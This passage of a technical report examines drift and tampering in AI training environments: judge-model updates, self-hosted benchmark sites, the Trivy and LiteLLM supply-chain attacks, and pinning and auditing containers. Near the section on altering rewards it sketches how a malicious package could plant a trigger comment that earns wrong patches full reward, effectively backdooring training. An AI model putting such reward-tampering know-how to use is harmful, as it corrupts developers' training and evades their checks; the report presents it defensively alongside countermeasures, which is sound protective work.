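In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) measured what happens when a newer version of a judge model replaces the old one. They had old and new versions of three openly available models score the same machine-learning research proposals with the same prompt. Because judges are inconsistent even without an update, Zhang and Yang also had each version score the proposals twice. The last column of the table gives the turnover beyond that variation.

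| Judge | Average score, in standard deviations | Share of the top 30% that changed | Beyond ordinary noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 more lenient | 37% | 12 points |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 stricter, possibly chance | 39% | 35 points |
| Mistral-Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 more lenient | 59% | 14 points |

The averages don't show most of the damage. The newer Mistral model gave 93% of the proposals the same score but still wrote a specific, sensible assessment of each one, so a person who read only the assessments would have noticed nothing wrong. Zhang and Yang also compared two commercial models through their public interfaces and found that GPT-5.5 was 0.73 standard deviations stricter than GPT-5.4.

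GRPO subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's score, so a judge that becomes uniformly stricter does no harm if it scores the whole group. The change does harm if it happens halfway through scoring a group. Suppose eight attempts are equally good, but the old judge gives four of them 7 points and the new judge gives the other four 6. The average is 6.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the first four get an advantage of +1 and the rest get −1. The algorithm then pushes the model towards the first four attempts and away from the others.

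A judge that reorders the attempts is worse, because adjusting the average cannot restore the right order. A judge that gives nearly every attempt the same score removes most of the signal and exaggerates the rest. If each of eight attempts independently had a 93% chance of getting the usual score, about 56% of groups would have eight equal scores and provide no training signal. If one attempt scored higher than seven tied attempts, dividing by the small standard deviation would give it an advantage of +2.65, however slight the difference.

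The version changes were announced and the judges scored research proposals, so the figures don't apply directly to silent updates or to training rewards. The same judge can also behave differently on other material. On code reviews, the newer Mistral model was more lenient than its predecessor but still distinguished good work from bad.

Zhang and Yang recommend testing a new judge on a fixed set of examples from the same field before relying on it, which takes about 200 calls. A developer could repeat the test during training to look for silent updates. Without these repeat tests, a fall in the average reward is hard to interpret, because the model in training is also changing. *Who Drifted* (2026) addresses this attribution problem and imitates a silent update by giving the same judge a stricter scoring prompt. Running the judge from a stored copy of its weights prevents silent updates.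 A dated version from a commercial provider offers less assurance, because the customer can't inspect the weights.

A frozen judge can still become less accurate if the work it scores changes. *PromptOps* (2026) calls this "judge drift", because the judge agrees less and less with the people whose standards it is meant to apply. In reinforcement learning, the work changes constantly because each update alters what the model produces.

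### Flags and monitoring

XLANG Lab added a field to each task's description that marks whether the task's environment is likely to change. Developers can use this flag to leave volatile tasks out of a training run or inspect them more often, but it doesn't prevent the changes. It also helps only if someone predicted the change. For example, a task that downloads its starting file from a reliable host may not look volatile until the host blocks the download.

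The team also says that, if it started again, it would continuously check that its tasks still work. A simple monitor could replay a known correct solution every few hours and raise an alarm if it fails. Replaying a known wrong solution too would catch a grader that has become too lenient. However, a redesign of a live website can break the recorded solution while the task is still possible, so somebody has to investigate each alarm.

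### Self-hosted websites

OSWorld 2.0, released in June 2026, replaces most of the live websites in its tasks with sites that the benchmark's users run themselves. It has 108 long tasks and 31 of these sites, including imitations of Gmail, Slack and a bank. XLANG Lab says it avoided the real sites because their layouts change, they have anti-bot measures, and their account histories cannot be reproduced. Most of the copies have different names, such as MailHub for Gmail, partly to keep agents from going to the real service.

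At the start of a task, a script loads a file that describes the website's initial state, such as the messages in an inbox. The agent then uses the site through its browser. At the end, the grader reads the final state from the site's database instead of searching the page for the result. The site's design changes only if the developer changes it, and the bookings, prices and messages stay as they were at the audit.

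The benchmark still depends partly on the open web, which agents can search and browse, and on a language model, which decides 11.53% of the total score. On a sample of 20 tasks, the four candidate judges agreed with human graders on 93.0% to 98.5% of decisions. XLANG Lab used the best one, Claude Sonnet 4.6. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) tested its agent on the same release of the benchmark but used a different judge, Qwen3.7-Plus, which also carried out the tasks. Results from the same tasks and websites can therefore come from different graders.

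When XLANG Lab corrects the benchmark, it now creates a new release and leaves the old one unchanged. Each release has a manifest that fixes the versions of the tasks, websites, benchmark code and virtual machine, and includes hashes of the tasks. This solves the problem of the 2025 repair, because a developer can keep using the audited release while someone inspects the next. The manifest doesn't cover the judge, so a developer has to pin that separately. Software packages inside containers also change over time, so they need frozen images and their own repeated checks.

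Self-hosting also requires every component to remain available. WebArena, an older benchmark, supplies its own shop, forum and other websites in containers. *Web$hell* reports that only 789 of the 812 tasks in a corrected version could be run, because the other 23 needed a copy of Wikipedia that was no longer available for download.

### Grading from recorded traffic

*WebArena Verified* describes that corrected version and reports an audit of all 812 tasks, with clarified instructions and rebuilt graders. These changes reduced wrongly failed attempts by about 11% for the one agent tested. Instead of checking the page's structure, the new graders use a recording of the traffic between the agent's browser and the website. The recording lists each request with its address, its type and the site's response, according to *Welcome to WebArena-Verified*, a guide from ServiceNow, the software company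 that maintains the project.

If the task is to open a to-do list, the grader checks whether the browser successfully requested the list's address. The link's position and appearance don't matter. ServiceNow's *Network Event-Based Evaluation* says this makes grading resilient to changes in the interface. The grader would still fail if the site changed its addresses, as Apple did.

The project also dropped model judges. ServiceNow's *Removing LLM-Based Evaluation* describes rewording tasks so that agents return data in a stated format, which code can compare exactly with the reference answer. This removes judge drift, but it only works for tasks with a definite answer, and not for checking the tone of an email, for example.

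Recorded traffic may be most useful in a training run because it lets a developer regrade old attempts without the website. If someone discovers in week three that a grader has been rejecting correct work, the developer can run the repaired grader on every stored attempt and count how many rewards were wrong. The recording doesn't replace the website while an agent is working, because the agent may click on something that no earlier agent did. WebArena Verified therefore still needs its containers to produce new attempts.

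Traffic checks can also give too low a reward for a completed task. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) presents Baya, an agent that can call a website's programming interface without using the browser. Baya can create the forum post that a task asks for and still fail, because the grader checks for a browser request that Baya never makes. The researchers had to build a separate grading system to compare Baya with browser-based agents.

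### The case for live websites

Real websites fail, move their buttons and ask visitors to prove they are human. A model has to learn to handle this, and it gets no practice if everything that changes is removed from its training environment. In *WAREX*, Kara and colleagues added simulated common website failures to three existing benchmarks, and agents' success rates dropped significantly. Training a small open model on examples of recovery from such failures improved its recovery rate by 88.9% relative to its starting level. An agent trained only on websites that always work would probably be less useful on the real web.

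WebGym, an open-source environment for training agents that read web pages visually, uses live sites and scores attempts against structured rubrics. A rubric might require the agent to name the cheapest hotel listed, and that requirement still applies after a redesign that would break an XPath. But if a language model decides whether the agent met the requirement, the developer has replaced a grader that depends on page layouts with one that may suffer from judge drift.

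The WAREX experiments suggest that much of the benefit of live sites is available without them, because the researchers chose the failures and could repeat them. Similarly, in ten OSWorld 2.0 tasks, the task's own script sends a new email or chat message that changes what the agent has to do while it is working. Simulation can't cover changes that nobody thought to include, which is the best reason to keep some live sites in training.

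A developer who trains on live websites can still keep most of the uncertainty out of the reward. The developer can record the pages the model saw in each attempt and have a judge with fixed weights grade the recording instead of visiting the site again. They can also search the recordings for CAPTCHAs and error pages and remove those attempts before training. This would catch most of the failures that XLANG Lab encountered on live sites, but not a page that looks normal and contains false information.

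## Trivy, LiteLLM and postmark-mcp: trusted packages that turned malicious in an update

The websites in OSWorld's tasks changed because their owners redesigned them for reasons unrelated to OSWorld. Software packages can change for unrelated reasons too, but attackers also change them deliberately, because every computer that installs the next version of a popular package receives their code. In March 2026, attackers moved from Trivy, a security scanner, to LiteLLM, a library that many AI developers use, and then to a supplier of AI training data. They stole passwords and other secrets. There is no public evidence that they altered any rewards, but the same kind of access could be used to do so.

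### From Trivy to LiteLLM

Trivy is a free program that checks software for known security flaws, and many projects run it automatically whenever they build a release. Its maintainer, the security company Aqua Security, describes the attack in *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026). In late February, attackers exploited a misconfiguration to steal a token, a digital key to Trivy's release system. Aqua disclosed the theft on 1 March and replaced its credentials, but some of the old ones still worked. The official advisory, GitHub's *Trivy ecosystem supply chain was briefly compromised* (2026), adds that replacing the credentials took a few days, and that the attackers could have used a valid token during that time to steal the new ones.

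On 19 March the attackers published a malicious version of Trivy, 0.69.4, and also changed versions that people were already using. Many projects run Trivy through trivy-action, a script on GitHub, and request it by a *mutable tag*, a label such as 0.34.2 that its owner can later point at different code. The attackers pointed 76 of trivy-action's 77 version tags at malicious code, and did the same with all seven tags of setup-trivy, a script that installs Trivy. Projects that used these tags ran the attackers' code at their next build, even if they had changed nothing.

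The attackers made the new code look old by copying each original version's author, date and description. Their script stole secrets and then ran the normal scan, so users saw the results they expected. One clue remained in the version history, where code supposedly from 2021 was built on code from March 2026.

LiteLLM, a Python library that gives programs a single interface to many companies' language models, was one of the projects that ran Trivy. Its chief executive and chief technology officer explain in *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) that their build system installed Trivy without pinning its version and kept the credentials for publishing LiteLLM where the scanner could read them. They believe the malicious Trivy stole those credentials. On 24 March, attackers uploaded LiteLLM 1.82.7 to PyPI at 10:39 UTC and 1.82.8 thirteen minutes later.

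Both versions collected passwords and cloud keys and sent them to the attackers. In version 1.82.7, the malicious code ran only if a program loaded LiteLLM's proxy server. Version 1.82.8 added a file that Python runs every time it starts, even for a program that never uses LiteLLM. Because of a bug, the file started a new Python process, which ran the file again and started another, until the computer froze. An engineer at the AI company FutureSearch found the malware while investigating a frozen laptop.

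LiteLLM's public source code on GitHub stayed clean because the attackers uploaded malicious packages directly to PyPI. An audit of the repository alone would have missed the malware. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* (2026) highlights this danger. An auditor of a training environment has to inspect the files that the setup script installs.

### How long the malicious versions were available

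Published figures for how long the malicious LiteLLM code was available before quarantine range from about 40 minutes to almost three hours. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives about 40 minutes. FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* gives 46 minutes, with quarantine at 11:25 UTC, and counts 46,996 downloads in that time. NHS Digital (2026) puts the quarantine at 13:38, almost three hours after the first upload.

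The best evidence is PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), because PyPI received the complaints and quarantined the packages itself. It reports 2 hours 32 minutes from upload to quarantine and more than 119,000 downloads. The first complaint arrived 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload, so the two shorter figures can't be right. Integrity360 (2026), a security company, also dates FutureSearch's discovery to 11:48, after the supposed quarantine at 11:25. PyPI and NHS Digital differ by less than half an hour.

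PyPI counted 119,000 downloads in 152 minutes, or about 780 a minute, while people normally install LiteLLM about 1,700 times a minute. From this comparison, PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of installations were unpinned and took the newest version.

The number of organisations exposed is much less clear. Download counts don't show this, since one company's automated build system may install the same package hundreds of times a day. The figure of "thousands of companies" comes from a statement by Mercor, one of the victims, which didn't explain how it knew.

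The malicious code could also outlast its removal from PyPI, because a container image built during those hours kept the malicious version until someone rebuilt it.

### The break-in at Mercor

Mercor recruits experts to help train AI models. Fortune (2026) names Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta among Mercor's customers and reports that the company confirmed the LiteLLM attack had affected it. Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), sent to its experts in June, says that the malware gave an intruder access to some of its systems from 24 to 30 March and that the intruder downloaded personal information. The packages were removed from PyPI within three hours, but the break-in continued.

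The intruder may have taken more than personal information. The extortion group Lapsus$ claimed to have about four terabytes of Mercor's data, including 939 gigabytes of source code, according to the SANS Internet Storm Center, a security news service. Mercor didn't mention source code in its notice. The breach also reportedly exposed customers' datasets, but Fortune describes those reports as unconfirmed.

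A break-in at a data supplier is more worrying than most because an intruder who can change the supplier's files may be able to alter what it delivers. Mercor's notice describes only downloads, and there is no public evidence that anyone altered its products. A customer that had kept hashes of earlier deliveries could have checked whether those files had changed during the break-in, but it would have had no earlier hash for files first delivered that week.

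### Who was protected

Whether the March attacks reached a project depended mainly on how it requested the software.

| What the project requested | Trivy | LiteLLM |
|---|---|---|
| The newest version | Exposed | Exposed |
| A version tag on GitHub | Exposed for trivy-action, except tag 0.35.0, and for setup-trivy | Not an affected route |
| An exact earlier version of the program | Safe | Safe |
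| A hash recorded before the attack | Safe, except for some old trivy-action pins | Safe |
| A package or script that depends on it | Depended on how that script requested it | Exposed unless a version limit or lock file excluded the new releases |

A GitHub version tag looks like an exact version, but someone can move it to different code. PyPI doesn't let anyone replace a published file, so a project that requested exactly LiteLLM 1.82.6 got the clean version throughout the attack.

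Pinning an exact version is still weaker than pinning a hash. One PyPI release can contain several files for different systems, and its owner can add more later, though the programmer Willison (2026) reports that PyPI now rejects new files for releases more than 14 days old. Before that rule, an attacker with a maintainer's password could have added a malicious file to a long-trusted release. Some users who had pinned only the version might have received that file, but a hash check would have rejected it.

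GitHub can lock a release against later changes. According to the advisory, this protected tag 0.35.0, although Aqua notes that the tag already pointed to the code the attackers were using as their base. GitHub also showed an "Immutable" badge beside the poisoned tags. Aqua suspects that the attackers moved the tags and then locked them. The maintainers couldn't reuse the locked names, so they published the restored versions under new ones, such as v0.34.0 instead of 0.34.0.

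Some users who had pinned trivy-action by hash still ran malicious code. Versions from before 9 April 2025 fetched a second script, setup-trivy, by tag, so the hash fixed the contents of trivy-action but not those of setup-trivy, which was malicious.

LiteLLM reached many users in a similar way, as an *indirect dependency*, a package that another package installs. FutureSearch found 2,337 packages on PyPI that listed LiteLLM as a dependency, and 88% of them allowed the malicious versions. Most of these (1,388) set a minimum version but no maximum. The count leaves out packages that depended on LiteLLM only through other packages, so the real number was higher.

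The engineer who discovered the malware also got it without asking for LiteLLM. According to FutureSearch (2026), a code editor started one of the company's old tool servers, which depended on LiteLLM, and the installer fetched version 1.82.8 within six minutes of its upload.

Integrity360 lists OpenHands, a framework for coding agents, among the dependent projects, along with CrewAI and DSPy. This doesn't show that OpenHands delivered the malware to anyone. That would have depended on which LiteLLM versions it allowed and whether someone installed it during those hours without a lock file.

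A lock file lists the exact version and hash of every package a project installs, including indirect dependencies. PyPI warns that the output of "pip freeze" isn't a full lock file because it records only names and versions. A lock file protects only the project that installs from it. If a library's developers lock their own builds but publish the library with a loose requirement for LiteLLM, their users still get the newest version of LiteLLM. A training environment therefore needs its own lock file, even if the developers of its packages lock their own builds.

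### The malicious release in October

After the March attack, LiteLLM rebuilt its release system. It separated the security scanner from the publishing step, began signing its container images, and adopted PyPI's Trusted Publishers, which replaces permanent passwords with short-lived credentials tied to a specific release system. FutureSearch had argued that Trusted Publishers would have prevented the attack.

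LiteLLM (2026) acknowledges that its own system built, signed and published a malicious version, 1.107.0, on 21 October. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) reports that an employee had accidentally put a master key in a public file in May. The company removed the file but never revoked the key. An attacker used the key on 10 October to obtain a token with control over all of LiteLLM's GitHub repositories, and then stole tokens from two engineers. The attacker pointed the release system at a malicious repository, started a release with one engineer's token and approved it with the other's.

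Approval normally required an account locked to a device in LiteLLM's office. The company had relaxed that rule the same week to publish fixes faster. Jensen and Wang note that the attacker could have removed the rule anyway, but that might have attracted attention.

The package was on PyPI for about an hour and three quarters. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) cites the security company Wiz's estimate that it was downloaded 49,000 times. The infected container images stayed available for about another hour. *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the tags "latest", "main-latest" and "main-stable" all pointed to them. The official container image had been safe in March because its builders had pinned its dependencies, but in October users who requested it by one of these tags got the malware.

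A signature can show that a package came from the expected release system, but not that its code is safe. Checking signatures would have exposed the March packages, which came from elsewhere, but not the October package. Pinning an earlier version by hash protected users in both cases.

### A publisher that changed its own package

In the Trivy and LiteLLM attacks, outsiders stole the publisher's credentials, but postmark-mcp's own publisher added the malicious code. The package was an MCP server, a program that gives AI assistants access to an outside service. It let them send email through the company Postmark, which had no part in publishing it. The first 15 versions worked as promised. Version 1.0.16, released in September 2025, added one line that secretly copied every email to an address belonging to the package's author. The security company Koi Security exposed the change that month.

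The 15 clean versions were little evidence that the next one would be safe, because a publisher who plans an attack has good reason to behave well until enough people rely on the package. The same applies to a training environment supplier's good record. Two-factor authentication and signatures wouldn't have helped either, since the account's legitimate owner published the malicious version.

Anyone who had pinned version 1.0.15 was safe. But some tool servers run on the publisher's computers, and users connect to them over the internet. The publisher can change such a server at any time, and the user has no file to hash. An environment that calls one has the same exposure as one that uses a live website.

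### Re-auditing every update

A developer can pin every dependency, inspect each new version, and adopt it only if it passes. Pinning has to come first, because nobody can re-audit a change they don't know about. Users of trivy-action, for example, saw no new version number when the attackers moved its tags.

Comparing the old and new versions' files would have worked well against postmark-mcp, whose update included a new line that sent email to a stranger. It would also have revealed the startup file in LiteLLM 1.82.8. Version 1.107.0 would have been harder because a reviewer couldn't simply read its compiled malware, but an unexplained compiled file is a good reason to reject an update.

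An audit that only looks at how the software behaves is much weaker. Trivy's scans finished normally, and postmark-mcp still delivered its users' emails. If an auditor had run the currency task with LiteLLM 1.82.7 installed, the scores would probably not have changed. Version 1.82.8 might have failed the test, but only because of its bug.

The main drawback of re-auditing is the work. If a task installs 80 packages and each gets one update a month, someone has to review more than two updates a day. A developer with thousands of tasks can reduce this by reviewing each version once for all of them. Updating rarely is even easier. In the currency task, a model can learn just as much with last year's arithmetic library as with this month's. If the developer builds the environment once and freezes it, they need to do a review only when they have a reason to change something.

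A re-audit can also miss code that stays inactive until a later date, which a pin then preserves.

### Waiting before adopting a release

PyPI recommends a *dependency cooldown*, a setting that makes the installer ignore packages uploaded in the last few days (three in its example). This setting would have blocked both LiteLLM attacks, since PyPI removed the packages within hours each time. It would also have blocked the malicious versions of another package, Telnyx, which were up for 3 hours 42 minutes. Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) traces the Telnyx attack to the same campaign.

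A cooldown may not help with mutable tags. The malicious trivy-action code was available for about 12 hours, but under version labels that were often years old. The attackers also copied the original dates, so a tool that checked the age of the tagged code could have accepted it.

Waiting also depends on someone else finding the problem. Willison calls cooldowns "our best defense right now", in the hope that others will spot the attack in time. In March, the person who spotted it had installed the package within minutes, and noticed the malware because it froze the laptop. If everyone waited three days, finding such attacks would be left to the researchers who scan new uploads for PyPI. They can scan a package without installing it in a real project, but they might have missed a quieter attack for longer than three days.

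Code written to alter rewards would be especially likely to go undetected through a waiting period, because researchers look for signs such as stolen passwords and connections to unknown servers. A package that changed test results only inside one developer's training environment would do nothing suspicious on a researcher's computer.

Waiting to install updates also delays fixes. PyPI therefore advises pairing a cooldown with a scanner for known security flaws. Dependabot and Renovate, two programs that update dependencies automatically, skip the waiting period for security fixes by default, but other fixes still have to wait. After the March attack, FutureSearch (2026) began staying a release or two behind on LiteLLM. It later deployed an older version and had a billing problem that a newer release had fixed three weeks before the deployment.

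In a training environment, the urgency of a security fix depends on where the software runs. A flaw in the currency task's arithmetic library usually does little harm in a container that has no network access and lasts for one rollout, so the developer can wait weeks to install the fix unless the flaw gives the model a way to cheat. A flaw in the software that isolates the container might let the model escape, so the developer should test and install that fix as soon as possible.

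For everything else, the developer can wait before auditing, which filters out attacks that other people find quickly. The auditor then inspects the exact files that training will use and records their hashes.

### How the same route could alter rewards

All the attacks described here stole data, and none is known to have altered a reward or reached a training run. Stolen credentials are easier to profit from. After the October release, according to Martin, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials within four and a half hours to see which AI models they gave access to. The profit in altering rewards is less obvious, and doing it requires some knowledge of how the victim trains its models.

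It wouldn't necessarily require more access, though. Suppose the currency task installs a package with a startup file like the one in LiteLLM 1.82.8. The grader runs its twenty tests in Python, inside the same container. Python runs the startup file before the tests, so the file could replace the function that records failures, perhaps only when the model's patch contains a particular comment. Wrong patches with that comment would then receive a reward of 1, and training would teach the model to write the comment.

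Running the grader in a separate container, with its own pinned packages, would block this version of the attack. The malicious package could still change the model's input during the task, such as the output of a command.

The grader's own software needs the same protection. If a grader uses LiteLLM to contact a judge model, a malicious version could raise or lower the judge's score before passing it on. Nothing in the task's container would change, so a developer who hashed only that container wouldn't notice.

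Cutting off the network would stop a package from sending passwords to an attacker, but it wouldn't protect the rewards, because the package can change a test result without a connection.

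## SWE-rebench V2 and the Environments Hub: freezing an environment and checking it again

A developer who wants to freeze an environment can store the finished container or keep the instructions for building it. SWE-rebench V2 includes finished containers for its main set of 32,079 coding tasks, but only installation instructions for about 120,000 others. The files in a stored container stay the same, while the instructions can produce a different container each time someone follows them.

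### From a repository to a training task

Badertdinov and colleagues started from 29.5 million pull requests, which are proposed code changes on GitHub. They looked for those that fixed a reported problem and also added or edited tests, because such a pull request supplies every part of a task. The problem report becomes the instruction, the code before the change is the starting point, the tests become the grader, and the accepted fix is a known correct solution. About 584,000 pull requests in 21,692 repositories met these and other conditions, such as a permissive licence.

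Next, the researchers had to get the old code to run. A language-model agent took the newest task in each repository, tried to install the project, read the error messages and kept trying to get the tests to run. The researchers then reused its installation commands for every other task from that repository. The agent succeeded in only about a fifth of the repositories when given one attempt at each.

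SWE-rebench V2 built a container for each candidate task and ran the project's full tests before and after applying the fix. It kept a task if at least one test failed before the fix and passed after it, which left 41,349 tasks. It then kept only those whose descriptions three language models all judged clear enough. The three-run stability check removed another 970.

The finished images take up 26.36 TiB, or about 0.9 gigabytes per task, and building containers for all the candidates took roughly 26,400 hours of machine time. A developer who deletes the images to save space may have to repeat much of that work and may not get the same containers.

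### A stored image and a recipe

Developers usually build a container image from a Dockerfile, a text file of commands. Badertdinov and colleagues print an example for the programming language Julia. Its first line specifies a base image by the tag "1.10-bookworm", and a later command installs twelve system packages, including a Fortran compiler and an encryption library, without specifying versions. Anyone who builds an image from this file gets the base image the tag points to that day and the package versions then in the Linux archive.

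The researchers' warning about drift therefore applies differently to the two kinds of task. Changes in package registries can alter any container built from instructions, but not a stored image that already includes its packages. A stored image can still drift if its tests or task description depend on something online. The team plans to rebuild the containers periodically to keep the collection working, and each rebuilt container is a new environment that needs its own audit.

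A rebuild can also go wrong without an error message. *EnvAgent* (Cheng, Low and colleagues, 2026) notes that a container may build and start with the wrong version of a package, or skip tests because an optional package is missing. The paper applies 2,108 checks across 54 repositories to find faults like these. Suppose a rebuilt container for the currency task lacks a package that fifteen of the twenty tests need, and the test program skips those fifteen. If the grader counts only failures, a wrong patch needs to pass only the other five tests to earn a reward of 1.

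A useful comparison of the old and new images covers the installed package versions and the result of every test, including skipped ones, on both a correct patch and a wrong one. Comparing the images' hashes is little help, because an image also records when its files were created or changed, so two builds with identical software usually have different hashes.

### Pinning one container

As first described, the currency task has almost nothing pinned. Suppose its settings also specify the image by tag, and the container stays connected to the internet throughout. A developer can pin the task in five steps.

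A registry stores an image as layers of files and a manifest, a short document that lists the hash of each layer. The image's digest is the hash of the manifest, so a change to any file also changes the digest. If the task's settings name the image by its digest, the container starts from the audited image or doesn't start at all. This prevents a moved tag from changing the image, but it doesn't fix anything that the setup script adds afterwards, which here includes the arithmetic library and the exchange rates. A digest in the first line of a Dockerfile protects even less, because it fixes only the base image, and the commands below it still fetch current packages.

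The developer replaces the package names in the setup script with a lock file of exact versions and hashes, and sets the installer to reject any file whose hash isn't listed. PyPI publishes the hashes. For example, its *rlenv_audit* page lists a source archive and a ready-to-install package for version 0.5.2 of an auditing tool, each with its own SHA-256 hash. Together, these steps stop updates to Python packages from changing the environment, including updates to indirect dependencies, as LiteLLM was for many of its victims. They don't cover system packages, which need their own version list. Source archives are another gap, because they can run code during installation that downloads more files. Ready-to-install packages avoid this.

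A local package mirror is the developer's own server with copies of the files listed in the lock file, and it can hold system packages too. It lets the setup script run without the internet and still install packages that the registry has deleted, which a lock file alone can't supply. However, some mirrors copy new releases automatically and will pass them on to any script that has no lock file. Whoever runs the mirror can also replace its files, so the lock file's hash checks are still needed to reject the wrong ones.

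*Bundled data.* The developer saves the exchange-rate file in the image and changes the script to read that copy. Remote changes at addresses known in advance can then no longer affect the environment, but changes to pages that the model finds by itself still can. For web research, the developer would have to bundle a whole collection of pages with a search tool. Prime Intellect's *Scaling Agentic RL*, published in July 2026, describes one such set, BrowseComp-Plus, which has 830 questions and a fixed collection of 100,195 web documents. The company's other search collections contain roughly 137,000 tasks and let the developer choose the search tool. If the developer chooses a live search engine, results can change from day to day.

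At this point the developer can run the setup script once, save the result as a new image and refer to that image by its digest. Every rollout then starts with the same packages and data, and the lock file and mirror are needed only for the next rebuild.

Cutting off network access at run time keeps both the model and the installed software from consulting anything online. This prevents changes that come through live pages, remote counters and graders that fetch current data. Code already in the image can still read the clock, so a package set to change its behavior on a certain date can still do so after all five steps. Some tasks also stop working, such as the version of the currency task that tests against today's rate. The same restriction is used outside AI training. Grand Challenge's *Runtime Environment* says that the platform, which hosts medical imaging competitions, runs every submitted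 container without network access to protect private data. Competitors must therefore include everything their program needs when they build the container.

The timing of the network cutoff also matters. Prime Intellect can run tasks written for Harbor, a framework for testing agents in containers. According to its documentation, setup for these tasks stays online, and the network restrictions start immediately before the agent does. A task with a "no network" policy can therefore still install a new package version during setup. Only the first four steps protect setup.

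### Running the tests five times

Pinning keeps the files unchanged, and repeated runs can show whether those files give stable results. *BeyondSWE* (Chen, Meng and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter version of the three-run check for its 500 coding tasks from 246 repositories. The team built each image and ran the relevant tests five times. For most kinds of task, the tests for the problem had to fail before the known fix and pass after it, while the project's other tests had to pass both before and after. The team discarded any task with unstable results.

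The extra runs catch some unstable tests, but not all. A test that fails at random one time in ten has a 73% chance of passing three runs in a row and a 59% chance of passing five. A test that fails one time in a hundred has a 95% chance of passing all five. A collection with thousands of tasks will still contain some unstable ones after either check.

More runs on the same day cannot catch later changes, such as a certificate that expires next month. Five runs spread over five weeks would take no more computing time than five on one day and would also catch some drift. Developers could find date problems sooner by setting the container's clock forward for some runs, provided the network is off and the code reads only that clock.

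BeyondSWE also shows how much updated dependencies can break. For one category of task, Chen and colleagues looked for projects that had to change their own code after a major upgrade to one of 23 widely used packages. They found about 7,000 candidates, of which about 1,000 ran reliably. Experts selected 178 of these, from 120 repositories. The model's task is to adapt the old code to the upgraded package. In an environment without pinned packages, the same kind of upgrade could break a task whose instructions don't involve the upgrade at all.

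To grade an attempt, Chen and colleagues copy the model's changes into a fresh container and restore the original test files, so nothing else the model left in its own container can affect the score. But a fault in the image would appear in both containers, because both start from it.

### Checking that the right answer still passes

Prime Intellect applied another check to collections that other groups had built. It ran each task's known correct fix through the full grading process in a new container and required a reward of 1. It also graded the unedited code and dropped any task that gave it full reward. When the correct fix failed, Prime Intellect retried it up to ten times to separate unstable tasks from broken ones. The check found broken images, tests that needed the network and expected outputs that had drifted.

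| Collection | Tasks before | Tasks kept | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2E-Gym | 4,578 | 4,522 | 99% |
| SWE-Lego | 4,432 | 4,323 | 98% |
| Scale-SWE | 20,181 | 17,202 | 85% |
| Multi-SWE | 4,703 | 2,232 | 47% |
| SWE-rebench V2 | 32,079 | 6,275 | 20% |

The 80% loss from SWE-rebench V2 is surprising because every task had passed three identical runs before release. Prime Intellect says it dropped some programming languages entirely because their images were broken, and removed tasks with unstable results. Dropping whole languages may have removed some working tasks too, so the 80% figure doesn't measure drift. Package updates are an unlikely cause, since they can't change a stored image. A difference in the machines, the network or the way the tests ran is more likely. If so, a buyer should repeat the check on the system used for training, even when the supplier has already done it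 elsewhere.

The check can't find tests that reject a different but equally good solution because, as Prime Intellect notes, the original fix passes its own tests by definition. It is also weak against a deliberate attack. It would miss the malicious package that rewards any patch that contains a particular comment, because the correct fix would still pass and the unedited code would still fail.

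The check is much better at finding accidental drift, such as an expired certificate or a changed expected output. Any developer can run both halves with a single command, "validate". No language model has to attempt the task, so the check takes little enough compute to repeat throughout a training run.

### What the Environments Hub checks

Prime Intellect's public Environments Hub distributes each environment as a Python package. Prime Intellect's *Install & Use Environment* shows that developers can pin a version by adding a number such as 0.1.3 to the install command. Without a number, the command fetches the newest version, and running it again later upgrades the environment. If a team sets up one training machine on Monday and another on Friday without pinning the version, the two can end up with different graders.

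Pinning an environment's version doesn't pin its dependencies. The sample environment in a Mintlify-hosted guide to the Hub requires version 0.1.8 or later of verifiers, the library that runs Hub environments. Prime Intellect has since introduced a new programming interface for verifiers and is retiring the old one. Because the sample's requirement has no upper limit, an installer working without a lock file could choose a release that no longer supports the interface the environment was written for.

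Pinning a package version also doesn't freeze a judge model that runs on another company's servers. The example of a model-graded task in Prime Intellect's *Tasksets* refers to GPT-5 mini only by name.

The Hub used to test environments automatically. As of May 2026, Prime Intellect's *Environment Actions* described how every upload started a fresh container, installed the package and ran its tests. The result stayed attached to that version so that others could see whether it had passed. By September, Prime Intellect had posted a notice saying it had removed these checks. They had run only at upload, so if a dependency changed a month later, the environment would still have shown the old pass.

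Developers can still audit a Hub environment themselves. The open-source tool rlenv-audit has a coding agent such as Claude Code or Codex carry out six checks and score each out of ten:

- whether the environment loads and its reward function runs
- whether the tasks match what the developer wants to train
- whether the reward separates good answers from bad ones
- how long rollouts take
- whether the prompts and outputs look sensible in practice
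- whether the tasks overlap with datasets that the developer names, such as a benchmark's test questions

For the reward check, the agent writes about 20 answers, including correct, wrong and badly formatted ones, and compares their rewards with its own judgement. The checks on speed and output quality use real rollouts on about 20 samples. All six checks are sensible before training, but none of them covers remote downloads, unpinned packages or code that depends on the date, so an environment could get full marks and later install a malicious update.

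The audit may not cover the package versions that training will use. According to the audit tool's PyPI page, the tool has to share a Python installation with the environment, so the installer must choose package versions that suit both. These may differ from the versions it would choose on the training machines. The developer can avoid this by auditing with the lock file that training will use. The tool also saves its results in a form that is easy to compare with a later audit.

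The table shows when each check runs and whether it could detect a change made a month after the audit.

| Check | When it runs | Could it detect a later change? |
|---|---|---|
| Three test runs, SWE-rebench V2 | Before release | No |
| Five test runs, BeyondSWE | Before release | No |
| Correct fix and unedited code, Prime Intellect | Before a collection becomes the default | Only if someone repeats it |
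| The Hub's former automatic checks | At each upload | No |
| rlenv-audit | Before training, at the developer's request | Only if someone repeats it |
| Starting-state check by Li and colleagues | At the start of every rollout | Yes, in whatever it covers |

### Environments on a supplier's server

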